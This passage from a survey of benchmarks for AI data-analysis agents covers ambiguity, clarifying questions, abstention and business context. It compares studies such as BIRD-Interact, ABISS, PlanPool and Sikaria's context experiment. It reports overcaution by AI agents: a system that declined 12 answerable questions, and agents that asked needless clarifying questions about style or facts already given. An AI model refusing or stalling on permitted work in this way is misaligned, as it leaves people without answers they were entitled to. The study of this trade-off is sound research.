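| 54, first tests | Claude Opus 4.6 in a simple loop | 44% |
| 54, first tests | Claude Opus 4.6 in PromptQL | 51% |
| 54, later tests | Claude Opus 4.6 in a simple loop | 55% |
| 54, later tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop | 60% |
| 54 | Torres and Mills's system | 95% |
| 104 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57% |

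The added datasets are harder. Without hints, GPT-5.5 averaged about 62% on the original 12 datasets and 48% on the five new ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 56% and 30%. The version change therefore accounts for some of the gap, but GPT-5.5's 62% on the original datasets is still far below 95%.

The original questions also seem to have changed. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 44% in the first tests to 55% in the later ones, with the same kind of harness. The whole gain came from four of the 12 datasets, and its scores on the other eight were identical. On one of the four, about stock indices, GPT-5.2's score also rose, from 35% to 93%. The researchers most likely corrected something in that dataset, such as an answer or a hint, and perhaps in the other three as well.

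This weakens one comparison in the first tests. PromptQL, which studies the databases in advance and builds a semantic layer from them, beat the plain agent by seven points with the same model. The plain agent later improved on three of the four datasets where PromptQL's lead was largest, so that lead might be smaller on the current data.

Torres and Mills's system also prepares before any question arrives. If one department calls its customer column `buyer_id` and another calls it `customer_id`, the system learns that the two columns play the same role. When somebody asks which customers use both departments' products, it gives the agent the columns for that role and other evidence the question needs, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the link each time.

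Their score also shows that the patents questions are solvable. Each dataset has equal weight, so a system that failed all the patents questions could score at most 11/12, or 91.7%. To reach 94.67%, their system must have succeeded on at least six of its 15 attempts at those questions.

EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*, the leaderboard's page, asks teams to run their own agents on the 54 questions at least five times and submit a file of answers. As with Spider 2.0, the correct answers are public, so a team can adjust its system to them before it submits. The 95% therefore measures how well a system can do on databases it has studied, while the 57% measures how well a general agent does on databases that are new to it. A company that plans to use one agent on one warehouse for years could reasonably care more about the 95%, provided the agent does as well on questions its builders haven't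 seen.

### Planted damage and real disorder

Ma and colleagues call the damage they did to the data stylised. They based the types of damage on the interviews, where customers reported identifiers that varied between systems and product categories that appeared only in the text of support tickets. Individual cases can still look artificial. In the Yelp dataset, for instance, the researchers removed the businesses' locations and had a language model work them into customers' reviews.

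In three datasets, the difficulties were already in the data, so they offer a rough check on whether planted damage is harder for agents than problems that occur naturally. One has news articles without topic labels, another has music records that describe the same song in different ways, and the third has stock exchanges that one table names in full and another identifies only by the abbreviation of an index. Without hints, GPT-5.5 averaged 51% on these three, compared with 58% on all 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on them than on the whole benchmark, and Claude did worse. These results cover only ten questions, so the evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to think planted damage is much harder.

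The damage may be artificial because the researchers moved or disguised values but kept the information, so a careful agent can always recover it. Real companies also lose information. An old system may have overwritten a customer's first order date, or two departments may hold different addresses for the same person with no record of which is current. Argo-Bench avoids this problem by leaving out such inconsistencies.

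Messy data in the real world usually has a history too, like the two mobile labels at Hex's invented retailer. An agent could learn that history from a note or a colleague, which would help with every later question about channels. The random stray spaces in DAB have no such history, so DAB tests whether an agent can spot and repair errors but not whether it can find out how they arose.

DAB also tells the agent which databases to use; for the book questions, the description names both. In a company, the agent may have to choose among dozens. *DSABench* (2026) tests that choice with 815 tasks and a registry of 303 database names. The agent must pick exactly the databases a request needs and plan how to combine them, and 618 of the tasks need more than one. An agent that handles DAB's mismatched keys could still fail a DSABench task by missing one of the databases it needs.

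The most important limit of DAB is that every question has a known answer, because the researchers kept the undamaged data. An agent that reports two conflicting records and declines to choose between them can only lose marks. In a company that has no clean copy of its data, that report may be the best answer possible.

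## Do agents notice when a question has more than one meaning?

DAB, like most of the benchmarks described so far, gives no marks to an agent that replies with a clarifying question. Other research groups have built tests in which the agent can talk to a simulated user. The right response in some of these tests is to ask for more information or to decline.

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) classifies a question by how many different SQL queries answer it correctly, given a database and its documentation. Queries that always return the same result count as one. A question is clear if it has one correct query, ambiguous if it has two or more, and unanswerable if it has none. In a university database covering students, teachers, courses and enrolments, for example, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean this term or the last five years. A request for the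 engineering department's administrative staff is unanswerable because no table lists them.

### Intent, business knowledge and implementation

Ambiguity of intent comes from the wording of the question. For example, "recent" has no agreed cut-off, and in "professors and students in engineering" it is unclear whether the professors must be in engineering too.

Ambiguity of business knowledge arises when a request depends on a definition the agent doesn't have. For example, staff at a property lender might ask about "property leverage" and mean the loan-to-value ratio, which is defined in the company's documents but not in its tables.

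Ambiguity of implementation concerns choices that come up only when somebody writes the SQL. Suppose a request asks for a function that divides the distance a vehicle has covered by the length of its route. The request makes sense, but it doesn't specify what the function should return if the length is zero. A request may also leave out how to round results or how to treat rows that have no match in another table.

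Benchmark designers disagree about what an agent should do when a definition is missing. Suppose a user asks for letter grades and nothing tells the agent which marks count as an A. Sullutrone and colleagues class this request as unanswerable and expect the agent to explain what is missing. BIRD-Interact, another benchmark, would have the agent ask the user for the definition. Asking seems more useful in an office, provided the user knows the answer.

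### Five ways to respond

An agent can respond to an unclear or impossible request in five reasonable ways:

| Response | When it fits | Example from the university database |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | The data or documentation settle the point | Checking whether the tables say "Computer Science" or "CS" |
| Ask | Only the user knows | Asking which period "recent" covers |
| Answer and state the assumption | One reading is much more likely, or a mistake is cheap to correct | Listing this year's courses and saying that "recent" was taken to mean this year |
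| Abstain | The data cannot support an answer | Explaining that the database has no administrative staff |
| Refuse | The request is for a forbidden action | Declining to delete enrolments through a read-only tool |

Many analysts would state an assumption and answer an ambiguous question, because the user gets a figure straight away and can see what to correct. Benchmarks rarely reward this. BIRD-Interact and ABISS check the final SQL of an ambiguous task against the meaning the simulated user has in mind, so an agent that guesses wrong fails even if it explains its guess.

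### BIRD-Interact and its simulated user

For *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), twelve annotators took clear text-to-SQL tasks and made the wording vaguer, removed details such as the number of decimal places, and hid entries in the knowledge base that comes with each database. A hidden entry can be one that links others. In one example, "urgent care" for museum artefacts depends on a vulnerability score, which depends on two other measures. Without the entry for the score, the agent cannot connect the term to the measures.

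For each missing detail, the annotators saved the part of the correct SQL that depends on it. They also checked that the task could be solved only with the missing information.

A language model plays the user. Earlier simulated users sometimes gave away parts of the correct SQL, so this one works in two stages. The model first sorts the agent's question into one of three classes:

- `AMB`: the question is about a planted ambiguity, and the saved piece of SQL supplies the answer.
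- `LOC`: the question is reasonable but concerns something else, such as the format of the output. A program finds the relevant part of the correct SQL.
- `UNA`: the question is inappropriate, such as a request for the solution, and the simulated user declines.

A second call then writes the reply. On questions that simulators should have declined, ordinary ones failed up to 67.4% of the time and the two-stage version as little as 2.7%. The researchers also had human experts play the user on 100 tasks. Seven models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their rates under the two-stage simulator and at 0.61 with their rates under an ordinary one. With only seven models, both correlations are imprecise.

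BIRD-Interact has two settings. In c-Interact, the conversation follows a fixed order: the agent receives the schema and the knowledge base, asks its questions, submits SQL and gets one chance to correct it. The number of questions it may ask is

planted ambiguities + patience,

where patience is normally 3. In a-Interact, the agent chooses freely among nine actions, such as reading the schema, running a query or asking the user. Each action has a price, and the agent's budget is

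6 + 2 × planted ambiguities + 2 × patience.

For a task with four ambiguities, an agent gets seven questions in c-Interact and 20 points in a-Interact, where each question uses two points. In both settings, an agent that solves the task receives a follow-up request that builds on it.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, completed 8.67% of the 600 tasks in c-Interact and 17.00% in a-Interact, counting both requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite strengths:

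| Model | Measure | c-Interact | a-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | First request solved | 14.50% | 29.17% |
| GPT-5 | Both requests solved | 8.67% | 17.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First request solved | 25.00% | 20.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both requests solved | 16.33% | 10.33% |

Huo and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 scored poorly in c-Interact because of its SQL or its clarifying questions. They gave it the conversations that two higher-scoring models had held to clarify the task, and asked it only to write the query. Its success rate rose considerably, so poor questions explain part of its low score.

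The overall figures also combine types of work with very different success rates. In a-Interact, GPT-5 solved the first request in 58.42% of tasks that change the database but only 15.61% of those that analyse it.

### Newer results on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 used BIRD-Interact tasks with newer models. In *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, Liu and Erdelt (2026) ran three openly available models in a-Interact with the normal budget, on a 300-task version with simpler databases. The models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, solved 16.3%, 22.7% and 28.3% of the first requests.

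Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, but removed the budget and the follow-up requests and kept only tasks the model could solve. For each task, they wrote a conversation in which the model had already asked about every ambiguity of intent and knowledge and received an answer. They kept the task only if the model then wrote correct SQL. This left 171 of the 300 simpler tasks and 225 of the 600 in the full set.

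The filter makes sense for comparing ways of asking questions, because a task that the model fails even when given every answer can't be used to judge the questions it asks. Opus 4.8 failed 62.5% of the first requests in BIRD-Interact's full set even after a perfect conversation. Some of those failures may come from implementation choices, which the prepared conversations did not cover, but much of the benchmark's difficulty seems to lie in writing the SQL.

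### Right answers that rest on guesses

Li and colleagues argue that a correct result does not prove that the agent understood the request. Let A* be the set of annotated ambiguities in a task, and A the ones that the agent's questions addressed. Their measures are:

- ambiguity recall = |A| / |A*|
- grounded success = 1 if the result is correct and A = A*, otherwise 0
- ungrounded success = 1 if the result is correct and A ≠ A*, otherwise 0
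- silent failure = 1 if the result is wrong and A ≠ A*, otherwise 0

Silent failure is narrower than silent error because it covers only wrong answers given when the agent didn't ask about an ambiguity. If a task has three ambiguities and the agent asks about two, its recall is 2/3. The result is an ungrounded success if the agent guesses the third correctly, and usually a silent failure if it doesn't.

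On the 171 simpler tasks, Opus 4.8 got 22.8% right when it had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions. But it addressed an average of only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in each task. Of its 127 correct answers, 69 were ungrounded. Of its 44 wrong answers, 29 were silent failures. In the other 15, it had asked about every ambiguity but still got the SQL wrong.

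Some ungrounded successes come from reasonable assumptions rather than luck. In one museum task, the order for ranking artefacts that need urgent care is annotated as ambiguous. An agent that lists the most urgent first without asking has made a sensible inference, and few users would want to be asked. Grounded success is therefore a stricter standard than most companies need, though it shows how often a correct answer depends on something nobody confirmed.

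The agent stopped asking early even though its instructions warned, in capital letters, that misreading the user would cost the company millions. When the researchers told it to ask a set number of questions, accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. In the ten-question runs, the agent asked about 9.5 questions per task, of which 4.8 matched an annotated ambiguity, 2.9 concerned unimportant details and 1.8 had no answer in the task. An average task has only 3.6 annotated ambiguities, so some of the 4.8 must have been repeats.

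They then asked the agent to explore the database, write a ranked list of questions and work through it. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked 3.3. After a few answers, it often wrote the SQL without asking the remaining questions, even though it had not judged them unnecessary.

### PlanPool

Li and colleagues' remedy, PlanPool, stores the list outside the model's text, where the agent cannot forget it:

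1. The agent explores the database and documentation.
2. It writes a ranked list of questions, and the harness stores them.
3. It asks the top question, drops one that has become irrelevant, or adds a new one. It can also go back to the database.
4. The harness accepts the final SQL only when the list is empty.

In the museum task, the agent began with five questions. It first asked which score to rank by, and the user chose the Conservation Priority Index. That made a question about environmental risk irrelevant, so the agent dropped it. Next it asked whether a column named `ConservePriorityScore` held the index. The user said no, the index had to be calculated, so the agent added a question about the formula. The column's name fits so well that an agent could easily have used it without asking and returned a plausible but wrong ranking.

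The table compares the methods on the 171 tasks:

| Method | Questions asked | Correct | Ambiguity recall | Grounded success | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides freely | 2.3 | 74.3% | 73.9% | 33.9% | 17.0% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 3.3 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 42.1% | 10.5% |
| PlanPool | 4.2 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 49.1% | 8.2% |

PlanPool clearly makes the agent ask about more of what is missing, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Its 1.8-point lead over a plain written plan amounts to three tasks, and on the 225 harder tasks it scored 67.1%, the same as the agent that decided freely. An agent that reviewed its own SQL for unconfirmed assumptions scored 70.7% on those tasks. All these runs used one model, which also played the user.

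### Which ambiguities models can find

Planning only helps if the model can detect what is missing. Liu and Erdelt tested this by giving four models the question, schema and knowledge base and prompting them to list every ambiguity. They compared this with a method in which the model writes ten different SQL queries for the request and turns the differences between them into questions. The table gives the share of annotated ambiguities that the three openly available models found.

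| Kind of ambiguity | Number | From reading the question | From comparing draft queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 826 | 85–92% | 76–91% |
| Implementation | 459 | 28–32% | 27–42% |
| Hidden business knowledge | 265 | 72–83% | 77–86% |

The models found most gaps in wording and knowledge, but few of the choices that arise in writing the SQL. Comparing draft queries helped them find some of these choices. When the annotated ambiguity was whether to keep rows that have no match in another table, the models found it 20% to 38% of the time by reading the question and 40% to 86% of the time by comparing drafts. Neither method found more than 15% of the ambiguities about rounding. The drafts often rounded differently, but the model rarely flagged the difference as worth asking about.

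That judgement may be right. BIRD-Interact's annotators marked all the implementation ambiguities as non-critical, and many do not affect whether the SQL passes. Adding the questions from draft queries to the list barely raised agents' success on the tasks. The list from reading alone raised success on the first request from 16.3% to 25.7% for the weakest model and from 28.3% to 31.3% for the strongest.

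The figures for hidden knowledge depend on a correction to the scoring. BIRD-Interact's simulator gives each clarifying question credit for finding only one ambiguity, but a hidden definition often counts as two ambiguities, the user's phrase ("property leverage") and the missing entry (the loan-to-value ratio). Under the official scoring, the same questions get credit for only 20% to 30% of the hidden entries. Li and colleagues' version of the simulator can credit one question with several ambiguities, so this flaw should have affected their results less.

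### Deciding whether to ask

Noticing that a question is ambiguous is harder than listing its ambiguities on request. To test whether agents notice, Sullutrone and colleagues mixed clear, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Three language models wrote the questions for databases from BIRD and Spider, and ten validation steps removed more than 60% of the questions. The benchmark asks each ambiguous question twice, for two simulated users who want different things. An agent that guesses can satisfy at most one of these users, unless it returns the columns for both readings.

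The test covered ten models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model first classified the question and then asked up to three clarifying questions. On average, the models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as clear. The next table shows their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from the BIRD databases.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Must answer at once | 20.3% |
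| Can ask, relying on its own classification | 53.7% |
| Can ask, and knows the type of question | 64.6% |
| Knows the user's meaning in advance | 72.4% |

Once a model asked a relevant question and received the answer, its SQL was nearly as accurate as when it had the intended meaning from the start. Most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from conversations in which the model never asked. Wrong classifications were especially harmful because the models acted on them. When Haiku 5.5 had misclassified an ambiguous question as clear, it asked for clarification in 3.0% of conversations. When it was given the correct label for the same questions, it asked in 59.6%.

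The models also tend to make the same guesses. When at least five models each favoured one reading of a question, 94.0% of them favoured the same one. A user who has a different reading in mind will therefore consistently get the wrong answer, and comparing the answers of several models would not expose the mistake.

Some of the questions labeled ambiguous may be fairly clear. Two experts who checked a sample of 130 questions found both readings natural in 84.3% of the ambiguous ones, and a model could reasonably treat the rest as clear. The experts also judged only 83.1% of the gold queries correct, so the models' scores are approximate, although every model faced the same flaws.

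### Tasks with no correct SQL

WarehouseReliabilityBench, Lee's set of 400 tasks, goes further in scoring responses other than an answer. Only 184 of the tasks have an expected result. The set has five categories:

- Standard questions have one reasonable meaning and need an answer.
- Ambiguous questions have two business meanings, such as registered customers or those who have bought something, and the agent must ask which one applies.
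- Unanswerable questions concern something the warehouse doesn't record, so the agent must abstain.
- Schema-drift questions involve a column that someone has renamed or retired, and the right response depends on whether the data survived the change.
- Adversarial questions invite a forbidden action, which the agent must refuse.

Lee uses four main measures:

- Business Truth Rate = tasks with the right response ÷ all tasks
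- False Success Rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers given
- coverage = answerable questions the system answered ÷ all answerable questions
- answer accuracy = answerable questions it answered correctly ÷ answerable questions it answered

The test portion has 80 tasks, 40 of them answerable. The table compares a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model with QueryProof, Lee's own system. QueryProof uses a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, but written rules determine whether it answers. For example, if a phrase matches two metrics in the semantic layer, QueryProof asks for clarification.

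| Measure | 32B model, prompted directly | QueryProof |
|---|---|---|
| Business Truth Rate | 24/80 = 0.300 | 43/80 = 0.537 |
| False Success Rate | 49/65 = 0.754 | 13/37 = 0.351 |
| Coverage | 36/40 = 0.900 | 24/40 = 0.600 |
| Answer accuracy | 16/36 = 0.444 | 24/24 = 1.000 |

The 7B model on its own reached 0.275 with worked examples in its prompt and 0.300 with definitions from a search. QueryProof and the 32B model each got half of the standard questions right. The gap between them came from the other categories, where the 32B model answered all 16 ambiguous questions and 13 of the 16 unanswerable ones. Of its 49 false successes, 16 were queries that failed to run and so would not mislead anyone.

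The comparison does not show that rules beat a larger model, because the 32B model had none of QueryProof's definitions or checks. Lee also acknowledges that one person wrote and reviewed the benchmark's tasks, rules and labels. When Lee judged 50 tasks again without seeing the earlier labels, 92% of the new verdicts matched the earlier ones, but only 11 of 15 matched on ambiguous tasks.

Lee also found that QueryProof's list of synonyms contained five phrases that could only have come from the test questions. These phrases matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks. Lee removed them before the test run, but acknowledges that having seen the questions may have influenced other design decisions.

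The 80 tasks also come from only ten templates, so many are variations on one another. When Lee allowed for this, the range of plausible values for QueryProof's lead over the 32B model ran from −0.125 to +0.562. The lead could therefore be due to chance in the choice of templates.

### The same task with and without the missing detail

An agent may fail an ambiguous task because of the ambiguity or because the task is hard anyway. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by giving agents a clear and an ambiguous version of each task. In each task, the agent builds a predictive model from a dataset. This is data science rather than the reporting most analysts do, but the agent faces a similar choice between columns.

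In 51 of the tasks, it is unclear what to predict. For example, the clear version of one task asks for the number of bike rentals, in a column called `count`. In the ambiguous version, that column is renamed `val_1`, the data include a decoy called `val_2`, and the agent is asked to predict the "value". The decoy has the same range of values and is about as easy to predict. In another 61 tasks, the target is clear, but the prompt omits how the score will be calculated.

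Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous runs, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Their final answers gave the user a chance to correct the choice in at most 4% of runs, so they rarely stated their assumption. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 on the clear versions and 0.32 on the ambiguous ones, but its average on the ambiguous ones rose to 0.52 when it could ask one question before starting.

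When the scoring rule was missing, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 when the column was missing. Most agents still worked towards the intended measure in at least half of their runs. An experienced data scientist could often guess the measure too, so saying nothing about the missing rule is easier to defend on these tasks.

### The cost of asking too much

Stoisser and colleagues also varied how freely the prompt let agents ask questions. With a permissive prompt, agents asked about most ambiguous tasks but also about many clear ones. On the clear versions of the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style. Other agents asked for information already in the prompt or for advice on how to build the model.

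No single prompt setting worked for both sets of tasks. When the column was unclear, a conservative prompt had Gemini 3.1 Pro asking for clarification on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. When the scoring rule was missing, GPT-5.4 never asked under the conservative prompt and Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of tasks. A missing scoring rule is easier to overlook than two columns called `val_1` and `val_2`.

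Li and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many extra questions it takes to get one more correct answer. PlanPool asked 1.9 more questions per task than the agent that decided freely and was seven points more accurate, which works out to about 27 extra questions for each additional correct answer. The ten-question runs asked about 5.3 more questions per task than PlanPool and were 7.6 points more accurate, or about 70 extra questions for each additional correct answer. That many questions may be worthwhile for a figure in a company's annual accounts, but even 27 may be too many for a manager checking yesterday's sales.

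Agents can also decline too often. QueryProof gave no wrong figures on the 40 answerable questions, but it failed to answer 16 of them, declining 12 and asking for needless clarification on four. Lee had added a step that holds back answers when the system's confidence falls below a cut-off. The cut-off was chosen on practice tasks, where the step improved results, but on the test tasks the step lowered coverage from 70% to 60% and slightly reduced the overall score. A company would need to set such a cut-off using its own questions and check it again as they change.

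These estimates assume unusually helpful users. The simulated users in ABISS never give vague or mistaken replies or change their minds, and those in BIRD-Interact take their answers from the correct SQL. A real manager may not know whether "booked" includes cancelled orders, and may guess. If the guess is wrong, the agent will return the wrong number even though it asked the right question.

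## How much does business context improve the answers?

A manager who can't answer an agent's question may still get the right figure if someone at the company has recorded the rule for calculating it in a form the agent can find and use. Companies record these rules in several ways, some of which help much more than others.

### One question, five kinds of context

*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) gives the example of a marketing team that wants to know how much sales pipeline a conference influenced. Pipeline is the total value of the deals a sales team is working on. The marketing team counts each customer account once, however many of its people attended. It ignores people who registered but didn't attend, and counts only deals that started after the event. The tables don't contain any of these rules.

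An invented example shows the effect of each rule. Alder, a customer, registers three people for a conference, and two attend. It already has a $50,000 deal under discussion before the conference and opens a $100,000 deal afterwards. Another customer, Birch, registers one person, who doesn't attend, and later opens an $80,000 deal. The right answer is $100,000. An agent that joins registrations to deals counts Alder's $150,000 three times and Birch's $80,000 once, and reports $530,000. In Sikaria's real case, an agent with only the table definitions gave an answer 4.4 times too high.

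Table descriptions are short notes on what each table and column holds. For example, a description might define `attended` as true for people who came. An agent that reads this drops Birch and one of Alder's people, which lowers the figure to 2 × $150,000 = $300,000.

A documentation page about marketing reports could state all three rules, but the agent would still have to find the page and turn the rules into correct SQL. Even after reading that each account counts once, it could write a join that counts Alder twice.

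In a semantic layer, somebody defines a metric, perhaps called `influenced_pipeline`, with the rules built in. The agent picks only the metric and the conference, the layer's software writes the SQL, and the result is $100,000 every time. If nobody has defined the metric, the agent can't get the answer from the layer.

An ontology formally describes the things a business deals with and how they are connected. For example, people attend events and work for accounts, and accounts have deals. The agent follows these connections from the conference to Alder's deals without repeating any deal. But an ontology that describes only these connections lacks the rule about dates, so the agent may return $150,000.

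The last kind of context is a query that an analyst wrote for an earlier conference:

```sql
select sum(amount)
from deals
where opened_at > (select event_date from events
                   where name = 'Spring 2025')
  and account_id in (select account_id from registrations
                     where event = 'Spring 2025' and attended)
```

All three rules are in this query, although the analyst may never have written them down anywhere else. The agent can change the conference name and run the query, but it will also copy any mistake the analyst made.

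### The 2023 insurance experiment

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of context. The researchers wrote 43 questions about claims, policies and premiums, using 13 of the 199 tables in a standard data model for insurers. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered them in two ways. In one, it received the SQL statements that define the tables and wrote a SQL query. In the other, it received an ontology of the insurance business and wrote a query in SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge graphs, which store data as things and the links between them. Software then translated the SPARQL into SQL, using a mapping the researchers had prepared.

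GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with the table definitions and 54.2% with the ontology. On questions that need more than four tables, it got none right with the table definitions and 35% to 39% with the ontology. Its SQL often contained columns that did not exist, filters on values that were not in the data, or joins that the database design did not support.

The 37-point gain can't be credited to business knowledge alone, because the experiment changed two things at once. The ontology gave GPT-4 more information about the business, and the mapping joined the tables for it. Sequeda and colleagues concede that the direction of the result was predictable and say they wanted to measure its size. They all worked at data.world, whose software ran the knowledge graph, and the people who wrote the questions also chose what the ontology would cover.

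### dbt Labs' semantic layer against raw SQL

dbt Labs repeated part of this test in 2023 and again in early 2026. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 of the insurance questions and ran each one 20 times with each model. In the text-to-SQL condition, the model received the whole schema and wrote SQL. In the other, it chose metrics and ways of grouping them, and dbt's semantic layer wrote the SQL.

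At first, the layer could not answer three of the 11 questions because they needed longer chains of joins than it can express. The researchers then asked a language model to add as few dbt models as possible so that the layer could answer all 11. It added three, which were also available in the text-to-SQL condition.

| Tables and questions | SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
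|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, 8 questions the layer covers | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Original tables, 3 questions it can't express | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original tables, all 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Three models added, all 11 | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer's overall lead was only eight points, less than one question is worth. Adding three tables raised the SQL scores by 20 to 25 points, more than the layer's remaining lead. Ordinary data modelling therefore produced much of the improvement that people credit to semantic layers. Better language models also helped a lot. GPT-4 had scored 32.7% with SQL on the same questions in 2023.

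The test has only eleven questions, and repeating each one 20 times measures consistency, not variety. The three new models were made to fit the test, whereas a company can't know in advance what people will ask. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 from a pipeline that builds its own description of the schema, with no hand-made layer. The test is therefore now too easy to tell good systems apart.

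Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how each method fails. SQL written by a model can return wrong data without warning, while a layer that can't answer reports the failure. That is an advantage for figures that go to a board or an auditor. But their claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong, because an agent can choose a valid metric other than the one the person meant, as can happen with "booked" revenue at Hex's invented company.

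Definitions can also help when models write the SQL themselves. Cube, which sells a semantic layer, had three models write SQL to answer 100 questions about a retailer, with and without a 4-kilobyte text file of business conventions and metric definitions. According to Cube's *semantic-layer-benchmark*, the file raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, and a gap that large on 100 paired questions is very unlikely to be chance. The file was written by hand for this database, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to produce equally good notes for a large one.

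### Sikaria's 107 questions

Sikaria's experiment from December 2026 is much closer to ordinary company work. Its 107 questions came from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts in the team's own business. Forty concerned marketing events and campaigns, and the rest covered product use, sales and customer care. The agent always had the same model, one read-only SQL tool and the same limit on steps, while the context varied across eight set-ups and more than 150 runs.

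| Context | All 107 questions | 61 questions that need a join |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions alone | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology | at most 44% | at most 18% |
| Metric definitions mined from analysts' past queries | 83% | 82% |

The first version of the agent that InfoQ describes had only technical information about the tables, and it did about as badly. Its developer said that some queries ran but gave wrong conclusions because the agent lacked business rules.

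Descriptions did help with questions that need no join. With the best descriptions, the agent got 47 questions right, including at most 11 of the 61 that need joins, so it got at least 36 of the other 46. With table definitions alone, it got about 27 of those 46. It struggled when it had to combine tables, as in the conference question, where one careless join multiplies the total.

Past queries show the agent how to join tables. The three set-ups that used past SQL scored between 70% and 83%, and even the lowest of these scores was far above the score with descriptions. In a separate comparison, the agent scored 84% when metrics were written as SQL and 75% when the same metrics were written in English. The whole gap came from questions with joins.

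The grading is stricter than in many vendor tests. The team ran the correct SQL for each question on a frozen copy of the warehouse and checked the result against a dashboard the business already trusted. A program marked the agent's answers, requiring counts to match exactly and amounts to be within half a percent. Refusals counted as wrong, which is fair when every question has an answer but gives an agent no reason to admit doubt.

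The past queries are a bigger worry, because the agent could have copied from them. The context came mainly from the log of SQL that analysts had run, and many of the test questions came from dashboards and requests that analysts had already handled. The log may therefore still have held the queries behind some test questions, which would let the agent copy their logic instead of applying a rule to a new case. Copying is useful in an office, where people ask the same things repeatedly. But if the agent did copy, the 83% would reflect its accuracy on repeat questions, and accuracy on new ones could be much lower. A cleaner design would build the context from queries up to a certain date and test it only on questions that people asked later.

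The comparison between set-ups also depends on how well the team built the lower-scoring ones. People wrote the semantic views by hand and built the ontology with a model's help, which took about 160 hours in total. A layer covers only the metrics that somebody put into it. dbt Labs extended its layer until it covered all 11 questions, while a layer written for 107 varied questions could easily miss many of them. That may explain much of the gap between 44% here and nearly 100% in dbt Labs' test.

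The profile site me.sh lists Sikaria as director of strategy at Atlan. Atlan's *Context Layer for Data Analytics Teams* describes the company's product as a shared layer of governed metric definitions for dashboards and AI agents. The winning set-up closely resembles that product. The numbers may still be right, but someone without a product to sell should repeat the experiment.

### Anthropic's opposite result with past queries

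Anthropic's data team ran a similar test on its own warehouse, described in *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). The team let its agent search thousands of SQL files from dashboards, data models and analysts' notebooks, and confirmed from the logs that the agent read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent had got wrong, but the agent was no more likely to correct its answers to those questions than to the others.

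Having the answer somewhere in old SQL is evidently not enough. If copying from the query log explains Sikaria's 83%, the system must also have been good at giving the agent the right query. The two experiments may differ here because Sikaria's agent received definitions that a program had already extracted and checked against the warehouse, while the other agent searched raw files.

But the two teams also disagree about extraction. Anthropic had a language model write metric definitions from raw tables and query logs, and these did worse than a smaller set curated by people. The generated definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities the team wanted to remove. If half the past queries for "active users" include fraudulent accounts and half don't, a program that summarises them can't determine which half is right. Sikaria's check against the warehouse might catch a definition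 that produces an impossible number, but it couldn't show whether fraudulent accounts should be counted.

Anthropic improved its agent's answers with a set of skills (instruction files) that tell the agent to try the semantic layer first. If the layer doesn't cover the question, the skills direct the agent to about 30 reference documents, which describe each table's grain, what the table leaves out and which mistakes to avoid. The agent never got more than 21% of Anthropic's test questions right without the skills, and consistently got more than 95% right with them.

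The team keeps correcting the documents when tests fail, and it initially required about 90% on a department's questions before that department could announce the agent to its staff. The 95% therefore partly reflects fixing the context until the agent passed. This is a good way to build a reliable tool, but it tends to overstate accuracy on questions nobody has thought of yet.

Context also goes out of date. Accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the documents weren't updated when the tables changed. The team now keeps both in the same place, and a check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the skills. About 90% of changes to the data models now include a change to a skill. Experiments that use a frozen copy of a warehouse, as Sikaria's did, can't measure this loss of accuracy.

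### Is a sandbox benchmark always incomplete?

Stancil argues that if the best way to improve an analytics agent is to give it more knowledge of the business, a synthetic test in a sandbox "will always be incomplete". In that case, a vendor whose product ranks eighth could fairly object that the benchmark left out the product's system for gathering company knowledge, which would be the main difference between products.

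The experiments largely support the premise. In Sikaria's test, adding context raised the score by 51 points with the same model. An openly available model started eight points behind another model but scored higher once both had the past SQL. For comparison, ClickHouse reports an 11-point gap between the most accurate model in its benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Running the whole benchmark cost $52 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

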